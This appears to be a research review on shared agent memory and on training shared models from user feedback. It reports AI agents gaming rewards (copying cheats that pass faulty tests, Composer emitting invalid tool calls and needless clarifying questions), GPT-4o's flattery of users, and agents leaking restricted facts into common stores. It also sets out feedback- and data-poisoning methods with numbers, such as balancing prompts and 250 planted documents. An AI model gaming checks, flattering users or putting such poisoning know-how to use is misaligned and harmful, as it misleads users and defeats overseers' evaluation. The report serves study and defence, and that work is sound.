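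These are shares of failures in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, so the share of all tasks is lower. A model did the screening, and the audit gives no estimate of how many cases the model missed. The audit also did not cover ShareMem. In ShareMem, an agent can't retrieve other people's preferences, but a personal value could still end up in a shared procedure if the model fails to blank it out.

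### Contamination without an attacker

The comparison system at least labelled each preference with the user it belonged to. Many shared stores keep past work without recording the conditions under which it was right. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects later users when everyone involved is honest.

The main example concerns three people, here called Ana, Ben and Chloe, who query the same hospital database. Ana asks for the number of patients last year, and the agent correctly takes this as the calendar year and answers 0. Ben asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores Ben's exchange. Chloe then asks Ana's question in the same words and gets 2, which is wrong for her. She can't tell from the answer that the agent used Ben's definition.

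Yang and colleagues describe such a system with three operations. Let M be the shared memory before Ben's exchange and M′ the memory after it:

M′ = write(M, Ben's exchange)

z = read(M′, Chloe, Chloe's request)

answer = respond(Chloe, Chloe's request, z)

The test for contamination runs Chloe's request twice, once with Ben's entry in the shared memory and once without it. If his entry makes the answer worse, it has contaminated her result. Useful sharing also changes answers, but it doesn't count as contamination because it doesn't harm them.

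They distinguish three types of contamination:

- *Semantic* contamination changes what a request means, as with "last year".
- *Transformation* contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed the number got "nonzero".
- *Procedural* contamination changes the method. One user wanted each patient counted once per procedure, and the agent then ranked procedures the same way for somebody who wanted every occurrence counted.

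The researchers tested two kinds of shared state. In one, an agent wrote code to query MIMIC-III and eICU, two databases of intensive-care records, and stored each question with its solution. In the other, an agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could read the full history of its conversations with all users. The researchers then added a cleaning step, in which a language model rewrote each exchange to remove local rules before storing it, or stored nothing if it could not separate those rules from the rest. The table shows the share of later users' results that the earlier exchange changed, without and with the cleaning step.

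| Setting | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |

Cleaning worked in Slack because the shared state was ordinary text, so deleting the sentence that stated a rule removed most of the rule. In the hospital databases, the rule could survive in the stored code. One user asked how a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The cleaner removed that instruction from the question, but the saved code still subtracted the lowest value from the highest, so a later user got 26 when the right answer was −1.

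Procedural contamination hardly fell on MIMIC-III, probably because a counting method can shape the whole program and there may be no single line to remove. A rounding rule, by contrast, may be a single function call that a better cleaner could find and delete. MIMIC-III also has a more complicated structure, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent copied stored code more often there because writing its own was harder.

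On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, 41% of failures produced no answer, which is inconvenient but visible to the user.

The rates of 57% to 71% do not estimate how often this happens in real offices. The researchers wrote 34 local rules by hand, paired each with later tasks similar enough for it to interfere, and kept only tasks that the agent got right without the earlier exchange. In the hospital tests, the memory held five entries and each search returned four, so even a random search would have found the misleading entry four times out of five. All the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may misapply inherited rules less often.

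The results are best read as the chance of harm once the agent has retrieved a misleading entry. If one in 50 questions at a company retrieves a rule that doesn't apply to it, and the agent misapplies such rules 60% of the time, then 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%, of all answers would be wrong for this reason. A company would need to measure its own rate of such retrievals, which depends on how varied its users' work is and how much they store.

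### Facts that reach the wrong colleague

Shared memory can also expose a fact to someone who should never have had it. The previous section described faulty searches that return another user's entries. In PiSAs, searches and permissions work as designed, and the leak comes from what agents write down or pass on.

PiSAs contains 265 invented workplace scenarios, in fields from hospital discharge to aviation. Each fact is labeled by whether the task requires it and who may see it. Every task can be completed without revealing anything improperly. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three arrangements: one agent with access to everything, one agent per person with a coordinator between them, and one agent per person with direct messages.

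With strong privacy instructions and no memory, the single agent used an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left out. The average fell to 26.4% when separate agents worked through a coordinator and to 19.0% when they messaged each other directly. Separation helped mainly because each agent knew less, but the agents also collected less of the information the task needed. Every combination of model and arrangement leaked something or missed a required fact in at least 79.6% of runs. This standard is strict because one leaked or missed fact counts as a failure, even in a run with many facts.

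The researchers then took agents that could send direct messages and gave each a private store, plus a common store that all could read and write. With these stores, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in this test, collected 14 to 25 percentage points more of the information it needed. Under the strongest privacy instructions, it also leaked less in messages, with improper use falling from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong people rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the strength of the instructions. The agents sent fewer messages because they could read the common store, and they had put restricted facts in it.

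PiSAs counts an exposure as soon as a fact is stored where the wrong person's agent can read it, even if the agent never does. Its figures therefore measure potential access rather than harm. Another limitation is that language models did the scoring, though they agreed with the majority of human raters on 88.7% of decisions.

Errors were much more common when a fact was connected to the task or seemed to be. In the single-agent arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol used 0.2% of personal facts with no bearing on the task, 35.7% of private details attached to a relevant fact (such as the reason for an absence), and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision. A filter that looks only for obviously personal material would miss most of these errors.

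### Cheating that spreads among agents

Stored work can also pass on bad conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six leading models. The agents worked together on programming problems and influenced one another through a record of earlier work. The experiments are therefore relevant to shared memory, although they did not study human users or assistants that serve different people.

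Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the test in a way the instructions forbade. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' previous submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

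A third of the team agents had already cheated in the first round, when the file was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed the sentence from the instructions of team agents with an empty file, 4 of 68 cheated.

Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, but the entry also contains a method that passes the test, which remains useful without that permission.

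Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and made one of them cheat in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating first spread, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

In the experiments, agents copied strongly from work they could see, but the effect carried over much more weakly through written notes. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty file. Among fresh agents that started with only an earlier agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

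Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid points to other tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and how often one appears in real teams of agents is unknown.

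A shared memory that admits only successful attempts, as ShareMem did on VitaBench, keeps out failures as long as its automatic check is sound. The risk is that an attempt passes the check by cheating, because the memory will then save it as a success and offer it to everyone with a similar task.

### Comparing the defences

An attacker can also plant harmful notes in shared memory, and Lin and colleagues describe attacks that require only an ordinary user's ability to send queries. Most defences deal with honest mistakes and planted notes at the same three points: when the system writes a note, while it stores it, and when it reads it back. The table applies each to Ben's rule that "last year" means the past 12 months.

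| Defence | What happens to Ben's rule | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Owner field | Chloe's search never returns his entry | She also loses anything useful in it |
| Scope label | The agent applies the rule only to the reports Ben meant | Somebody has to set the scope correctly |
| Expiry date | The system deletes the rule after a set time | Chloe may ask before then |
| Cleaning before storage | The system removes the rule and keeps the rest | The rule can survive in stored code |
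| Check before use | The agent compares the rule with Chloe's request, or asks her what she means | It takes time, and the model can misjudge |

Owner fields are the most dependable of these methods, if software outside the model enforces them. In Lum and Zhang's system, each note records the user it concerns, the agent that wrote it, its type, and whether other agents may see it. If the last field is missing or garbled, the system treats the note as private. In 450 trials with all notes set to private, no note reached another agent.

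This guarantee covers who can see a note, not whether the note is right. It also fails if the system mistakes one user for another. Lum and Zhang found that using the requesting agent's identifier instead of the user's caused the system to confuse users when several trials ran at once. They moved user identification into the central software.

Labels that the model only reads are weaker safeguards. The agents ordered the hot milk tea and the business-class ticket even though they had been told whose preferences they were reading, and Vaid's agents copied cheats that were marked as rejected. For GPT-4.1, telling agents that the file only described what teammates had done cut copying from 86% to 80%, while a note saying that the test was faulty cut it to 44%. A specific reason not to use an entry worked much better than a general caution, but the agents still copied often enough that removing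 the entry would have been safer.

A scope label can also help a search find relevant material, a more modest use than preventing harm. ShareMem searches first for experience from the same website and uses other sites only if there are places left to fill. In Mind2Web tests, this added 0.9 points for one model and made almost no difference for another. Scope is harder to define for Ben's rule, which applies to a particular report and may not apply to anyone else's work in his department.

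Expiry dates help with notes that were once correct but are now outdated. For some organisations with a custom retention period, Anthropic deletes memory entries that nobody has updated within that period. This would eventually remove notes about a finished project or an old address, but it would not help Chloe if she asked her question five minutes after Ben.

Cleaning memory at write time means one correction protects every later reader. It works well for conversational notes, as the Slack results show, but poorly for code. Yang and colleagues suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code from it each time. That would save less work than reusing stored code, and the agent might make more mistakes of its own on a database as complicated as MIMIC-III.

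Strict admission rules have a drawback too. When Hu and colleagues started Mind2Web agents with empty memories and admitted only nearly perfect attempts, the shared pool covered 15 websites by the end, compared with 58 under a looser standard. Scores were highest with a standard between these two, but by only about one point.

Checks at read time can catch what earlier steps missed, because the system doesn't know who is asking, or for what, until then. Microsoft recommends checking each retrieved memory for relevance, freshness and signs of tampering before using it. For Ben's rule, the most reliable check may be to ask Chloe which period she wants. Asking about every inherited assumption would soon become tiresome, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask only about rules that would change the answer.

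If a bad entry gets through all of this, somebody has to find it and undo its effects. Microsoft wants its audit logs to link each memory to the source document and to the later answers it influenced. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues that shows why such a trail is needed. In it, an agent built new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

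## Training a shared model on users' conversations and feedback

Training on users' conversations changes the weights of the next release, so an administrator can't find and delete a mistake as they could a bad note in shared memory. Providers all follow much the same steps. They select the conversations they are allowed to use, filter them, turn users' actions into a score, adjust the weights, test the new model and release it. If the tests miss a serious problem, the provider has to withdraw the release. OpenAI went through these steps five times for the main model in ChatGPT in the year to May 2025. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, can do so several times a day.

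### Whose conversations the provider uses

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI trains on content from the API and from business, education and healthcare workspaces only if the organisation chooses to share it.

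Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change to training on these chats unless the user opts out, which took effect on 8 October 2025. The change applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code use under those plans, but not to business customers. Google also trains on consumers' Gemini chats by default, as BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* notes.

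A user who opts out late cannot take back what the company has already used. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the user's data stays in models that it has already trained, and in training runs that have already started. There is also an exception for safety. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for review, the company may use it to train models that detect misuse, whatever the user chose, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

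Cursor asks new users to choose whether to turn on Privacy Mode. If it is off, the company may train on their prompts, edits and code, according to DeleteMe's *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*. If it is on, as it is by default for Enterprise teams, Cursor never uses their code for training. A user on Cursor's forum quotes the company as saying that more than half of all users have Privacy Mode on, in *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. Each request carries a label with the user's choice, and if the label is missing, the server treats Privacy Mode as on.

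Opting out keeps a user's conversations from training the shared model, but that user still gets a model trained partly on other people's conversations.

Before training, the provider filters the data it has collected. OpenAI, for example, takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in it. It's harder to separate corrections that apply to everyone from those that apply to one person. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is right for that user, but a model trained on it might leave cheese out of pasta recipes for everyone.

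In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) looked for criticisms and corrections of this kind in real conversations. They had a model decide whether each one should apply to all future users with the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and marked 86.1% as correct. If other products are similar, about half of users' corrections belong in their personal memory, if anywhere, and training a shared model on all of them would cause contamination that nobody could delete.

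### Turning what users do into a reward

Training needs a reward, a number that rates how good an answer was. The simplest source is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but the people who press it may not be typical users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people who had given feedback on ChatGPT. Over three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. They recruited partly through forums for programmers and keen ChatGPT users, so the real imbalance may be smaller. They also argue that the buttons encourage quick verdicts on single answers and discourage feedback from groups.

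A user's reply to an answer can be more informative than a rating. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models flawed answers to revise, with and without the user's criticism. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the criticism and 89% with it, and a small model went from 26% to 53%. Another model scored the revisions, and it agreed poorly with human annotators on these examples. The evidence is firmer for examples where the researchers had planted the errors and so knew the right correction. There, the large model improved from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one from 42.7% to 77.9%.

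An edit also shows what a good answer would have been. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the edits of developers at Tencent Cloud. When the model suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the developer moves on, it treats the text between those two passages as the right answer. A second model trims this to the piece the developer needed at that moment, and training makes the first model more likely to suggest that piece straight away. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that users leave the text correct, which is reasonable for professionals responsible for their code but much less so for someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

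Training on user feedback can also teach a model when to stay silent. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and bad predictions are distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is more than 25%, so a model trained on this reward should learn to show nothing when p is lower.

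Small choices in the reward can have large effects. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. *The road to better completions* describes GitHub's move to measures that include how many of the suggested characters stay in the code.

### How a reward changes the weights

Most systems that learn from rewards use some version of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and the training software makes those that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low ones less likely. With W for the weights and C for the context, as before, and y for the answer the model gave, the simplest form of the update is

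W′ = W + η (r − b) ∇ log P(y | W, C).

Here r is the reward for the answer and b is a baseline. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* uses the average reward in the batch as the baseline. The last term is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the answer's probability, and η sets the size of the step. The weights move in that direction if the answer did better than average, making r − b positive, and in the opposite direction if it did worse.

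For example, a toy model might have a single weight, w, and pick the first of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0, this probability is 50%. The model gives the first answer, a user likes it, and r − b is 1. With η = 0.4, the update raises w to 0.2 and the probability of the first answer to about 55%. If the user had disliked the answer and r − b had been −1, the probability would have fallen to about 45%.

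The updated weights W′ contain no record of who gave the reward, so a rating from Ana changes Ben's answers as much as her own. It also changes answers to questions that nobody has rated, because the model uses the same weights to answer them. Dong and colleagues found that the model trained on Tencent Cloud developers' edits also worked better for users outside the company. In practice, an update averages over many answers, so one ordinary rating moves the weights very little.

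The method also gives the company a reason to release updates quickly, because the formula gives a sound estimate only if the answers came from the model that the software is updating. After one update, all the collected answers come from the previous model. To get fresh data, the company has to give the new version to users and observe how they use it.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor first did this with Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day when Jackson and colleagues described it in September 2025. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones.

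In March 2026, the company described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Composer's earlier training used simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training on real sessions removes a source of error.

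Each round takes about five hours and begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor's servers convert these responses into rewards. The training system then adjusts all the weights and runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' programming sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, the company releases the new version.

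Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results between groups of users given different versions. The test ran behind Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If the first figure is a relative change, as the last must be, a programmer who used to keep 800 of every 1,000 edits would keep about 818. The gain for each user was modest, but everyone on Auto could benefit within days or even hours of the behaviour that produced it.

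The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards. They show that the loop does what Cursor built it to do, but they are weaker evidence about qualities that users don't notice in the first hour. For example, a programmer may keep an edit that contains a security hole, and the training would still reward it.

### How Composer gamed the reward

A model can earn a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

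To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so these calls never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The formula above helps to explain why. A failed attempt with a valid call made valid calls less likely on that kind of task, while a discarded example changed nothing, so invalid calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

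In the other case, Composer learned to respond to risky requests by asking clarifying questions instead of editing code. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

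Tab's simplified reward has the same structure, since showing nothing also scores zero. This is useful for Tab because a programmer can keep typing if no suggestion appears. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug needs the fix, and a question may only delay it.

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but they argue that it also makes hacking easier to detect. In a simulation, reward hacking just raises the model's score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This argument has some merit, and the company did repair both faults. But users can expose a hack only after they have received the version that contains it. The argument also depends, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves, on the reward capturing what users want.

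Slower training gives developers a chance to find such habits before users encounter them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the next major version on simulated tasks. During training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. These faults resemble the ones in the live product, so simulation doesn't prevent reward hacking, but the developers say they add rewards against such behaviour when they find it during training.

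### Later work and other fast learners

One reward for a whole session becomes less useful as sessions get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, with users returning only to judge the finished result. Such feedback should be more reliable, but it gives little indication of which of several hundred steps went wrong. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a way to correct single mistakes during training. One example in Cursor's *Composer 2.5* is a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, measures how this changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that turn only.

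User data from Cursor has since gone into a much larger model, Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the company trained it jointly with SpaceXAI on material that included trillions of tokens of real exchanges between developers and agents. The model had a conventional release in July 2026, without a new version every few hours. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, as The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports, and by the end of November the product had become Grok Build. People who let a small programming company learn from their sessions in 2025 were therefore helping to build a general-purpose model a year later. Privacy Mode applies to Grok 4.5 as it does to other models.

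Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in February 2026 to improve Grok weekly, based on use and feedback. Even at that pace, the cycle would be over thirty times slower than Cursor's loop at its fastest.

Some research systems are designed to remove the separate release. *CLaaS* (2026) collects an agent's sessions as people use it, trains on them in the background and loads the new weights into the running server. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers an open-source version of Cursor's approach, which trains on each accepted or rejected suggestion. It recommends an A/B test against the original model before wider use.

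A model that keeps training on reactions to its own output could in principle get worse with each round. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained models on stored feedback, had them answer new tasks for simulated users, and trained them again on the reactions. The models improved in both rounds with every method compared. This is encouraging, but two rounds with simulated users are a short trial compared with a loop that can run four times a day.

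### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Users set out to corrupt it and soon had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In 2025, OpenAI released a model that flattered its users, probably in part because ordinary people had given good ratings to answers they liked.

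OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was overly agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, some of them for very personal advice. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

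OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

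An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Only the weight given to ratings has changed, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

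It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the shift. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift, but it calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a test of the same update without the ratings. OpenAI also saw cases in which personal memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked its safety, had experienced staff talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but that test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem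 if ratings had helped to cause it.

Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers instead of the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics look good. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first account, it also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This addresses the cause more directly than another test would, but it takes longer, because the company has to wait to find out whether people are still satisfied.

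Replacing users' judgments with another model's would create different errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases from real conversations in which only the revision that used the user's criticism fixed the problem. A strong judging model preferred that revision 34% of the time when a large model wrote both versions, and 54% of the time when a small model did. An automated judge may therefore miss the improvements that only users could have suggested.

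### Learning quickly or keeping a tested model

OpenAI's slow release schedule did not prevent a bad update, but it made the update easy to withdraw because there was one earlier version to return to. The company took about three days from the start of the rollout to be sure of the problem. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out 14 more versions in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. It would then have to work out when the fault began and give up any useful learning that came after it. Small changes are also harder to notice, so if a model becomes 1% more flattering with each version, a test of any one version against the last is unlikely to reveal the problem.

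A company that uses the assistant in its own product may spend weeks checking that a model handles its customers' requests properly, but the results apply only to the version it tested. Fixed model identifiers, such as Anthropic's, let the company keep that version until it is ready to test another. With a setting like Auto, it gives up that control in return for steady improvement.

Training a shared model on user feedback makes most sense where users find out quickly whether an answer was good. A programmer runs the code and keeps it or throws it away, and Cursor usually gets this feedback within an hour. Even so, Cursor had to correct its reward at least twice. A user who asks for advice on a marriage or an illness may press thumbs-up at once and discover any harm months later, if at all. A frequently updated model would be trained on that approval long before any evidence of harm arrived,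 so the case for slower releases and for tests that do not rely on users' approval is much stronger for general assistants.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tuned to particular organisations or types of work. This would limit the spread of bad habits, since a habit learned from one company's engineers would stay in that company's version. But each version would get feedback from fewer people, so each person would have more influence over what it learns.

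## How much one user or a small group can change the shared model

Even when a company trains its assistant on feedback from millions of people, one user who picks an obscure subject may supply most of the feedback on it. Users rate answers to millions of different questions, and many subjects get hardly any ratings. If everyone rated answers to the same question, as voters do in an election, the other ratings would probably outweigh any single user's.

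Feedback poisoning means giving ratings or other feedback to change a model that others will use. The company collects the ratings and trains on them, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The danger depends on how many ratings the attacker needs and whether honest feedback counteracts them.

### An attack with only prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with the same access as any other user. The attacker chooses what to ask and how to rate the answers, but the model writes the answers. The attacker can reward a false claim only after the model makes it, so the prompt has to make the true and false answers about equally likely.

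A toy model with only two answers shows why this balance helps the attacker. If the model gives the false answer with probability P, the term ∇ log P in the training formula equals 1 − P, which sets how strongly a thumbs-up for that answer changes the model. At P = 99%, the term is only 0.01, so a thumbs-up changes little. At P = 0.1%, it is almost 1, but the attacker has to ask about a thousand times to see the false answer once. At 50%, the term is 0.5 and the attacker can reward the false answer in about half of the attempts. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials when the researchers asked in this way, so the first step, getting the model to give the false answer, works on a much stronger model than the ones they trained.

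In the first experiment, the false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The training set had 2,000 rated examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on how closely the attacker's prompts resembled the questions other users would ask. When the researchers wrote the false examples directly into the training data, as an insider could, instead of relying on ratings, the rate was 97%.

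Another experiment used false financial news. The untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, since small models often guess on such questions. After training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones, it chose the false headline 73% of the time.

These experiments suggest that ratings can change what a model presents as true, as well as its tone. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI deliberately used feedback on false ChatGPT answers, together with other labelled data, to make GPT-4 less likely to invent things.

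### Why honest feedback does not cancel the signal

In the news experiment, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on the amount of clean data around them. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that the poisoned examples all push the weights the same way, while feedback on other subjects is "largely orthogonal", meaning it pushes in unrelated directions. They did not measure these directions.

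The idea is easy to put in numbers. Let v be the direction in which the weights must move to make the false claim more likely. Each poisoned rating moves them a distance s along v. An honest rating of a pasta recipe moves them mostly in other directions, and its small effect along v, of typical size c, is as likely to be negative as positive. After p poisoned and n honest ratings, the movement along v is roughly

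ps ± c√n.

With invented values of s = 1 and c = 0.1, 100 poisoned ratings contribute 100, and 10,000 honest ones contribute about 10 in either direction. A million honest ratings would contribute about 100 in either direction, which is enough to hide the attack in some training runs and strengthen it in others, but they would not cancel it on average.

Companies average the updates within each batch of examples, but adding more data does little to dilute a poisoned rating's effect if the batch size stays the same. More data means more batches, and in a single pass through the data each poisoned rating still contributes once, so its total effect is about the same.

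Honest ratings of the same claim counteract the attacker's ratings. If the attacker tries to change what the model says about a famous company, thousands of other users may be rating correct answers about it. A small clinic lacks this protection, because a rival could reward false claims about it for weeks without anyone else rating an answer about the clinic.

### Choosing a false claim and volunteering it

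The results above come from multiple-choice tests, and people rarely use an assistant that way. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the attack mostly failed. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. It repeated the false claim in 16% of answers in a preliminary test where half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, a larger share of the feedback than any real attacker is likely to supply.

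Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skip a check on whether a connection is genuine, and 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 were enough to put this flaw in 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does than to teach it a fact that contradicts its earlier training. If so, programming assistants are more vulnerable than the results on invented animals imply.

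*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in a different test. After training on preference data in which a tenth of the pairs were poisoned, the models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the answers they wrote themselves only partly reflected that preference.

Hillel and colleagues showed that a few hundred ratings can alter a model, but not that anyone could do this to ChatGPT. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters, simulated the users' ratings, and trained on them directly. A commercial provider may filter the ratings, combine them with paid reviewers' judgments or give them little weight. The effect also depended on the training method. When the method learned from pairs of answers instead of single ratings, the reported effect was 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers.

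### Whether larger models need more poison

Growth in training data alone may not protect large models from poisoning, because an attacker does not seem to need control of a fixed share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100.

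The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their data. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, the attack would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's 0.0035%. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. When they trained an existing model further, the number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

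This supports the finding on ratings, but Souly and colleagues wrote the poisoned text themselves, whereas someone who gives ratings has to get the model to produce it. Their attack also had a simple goal, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it.

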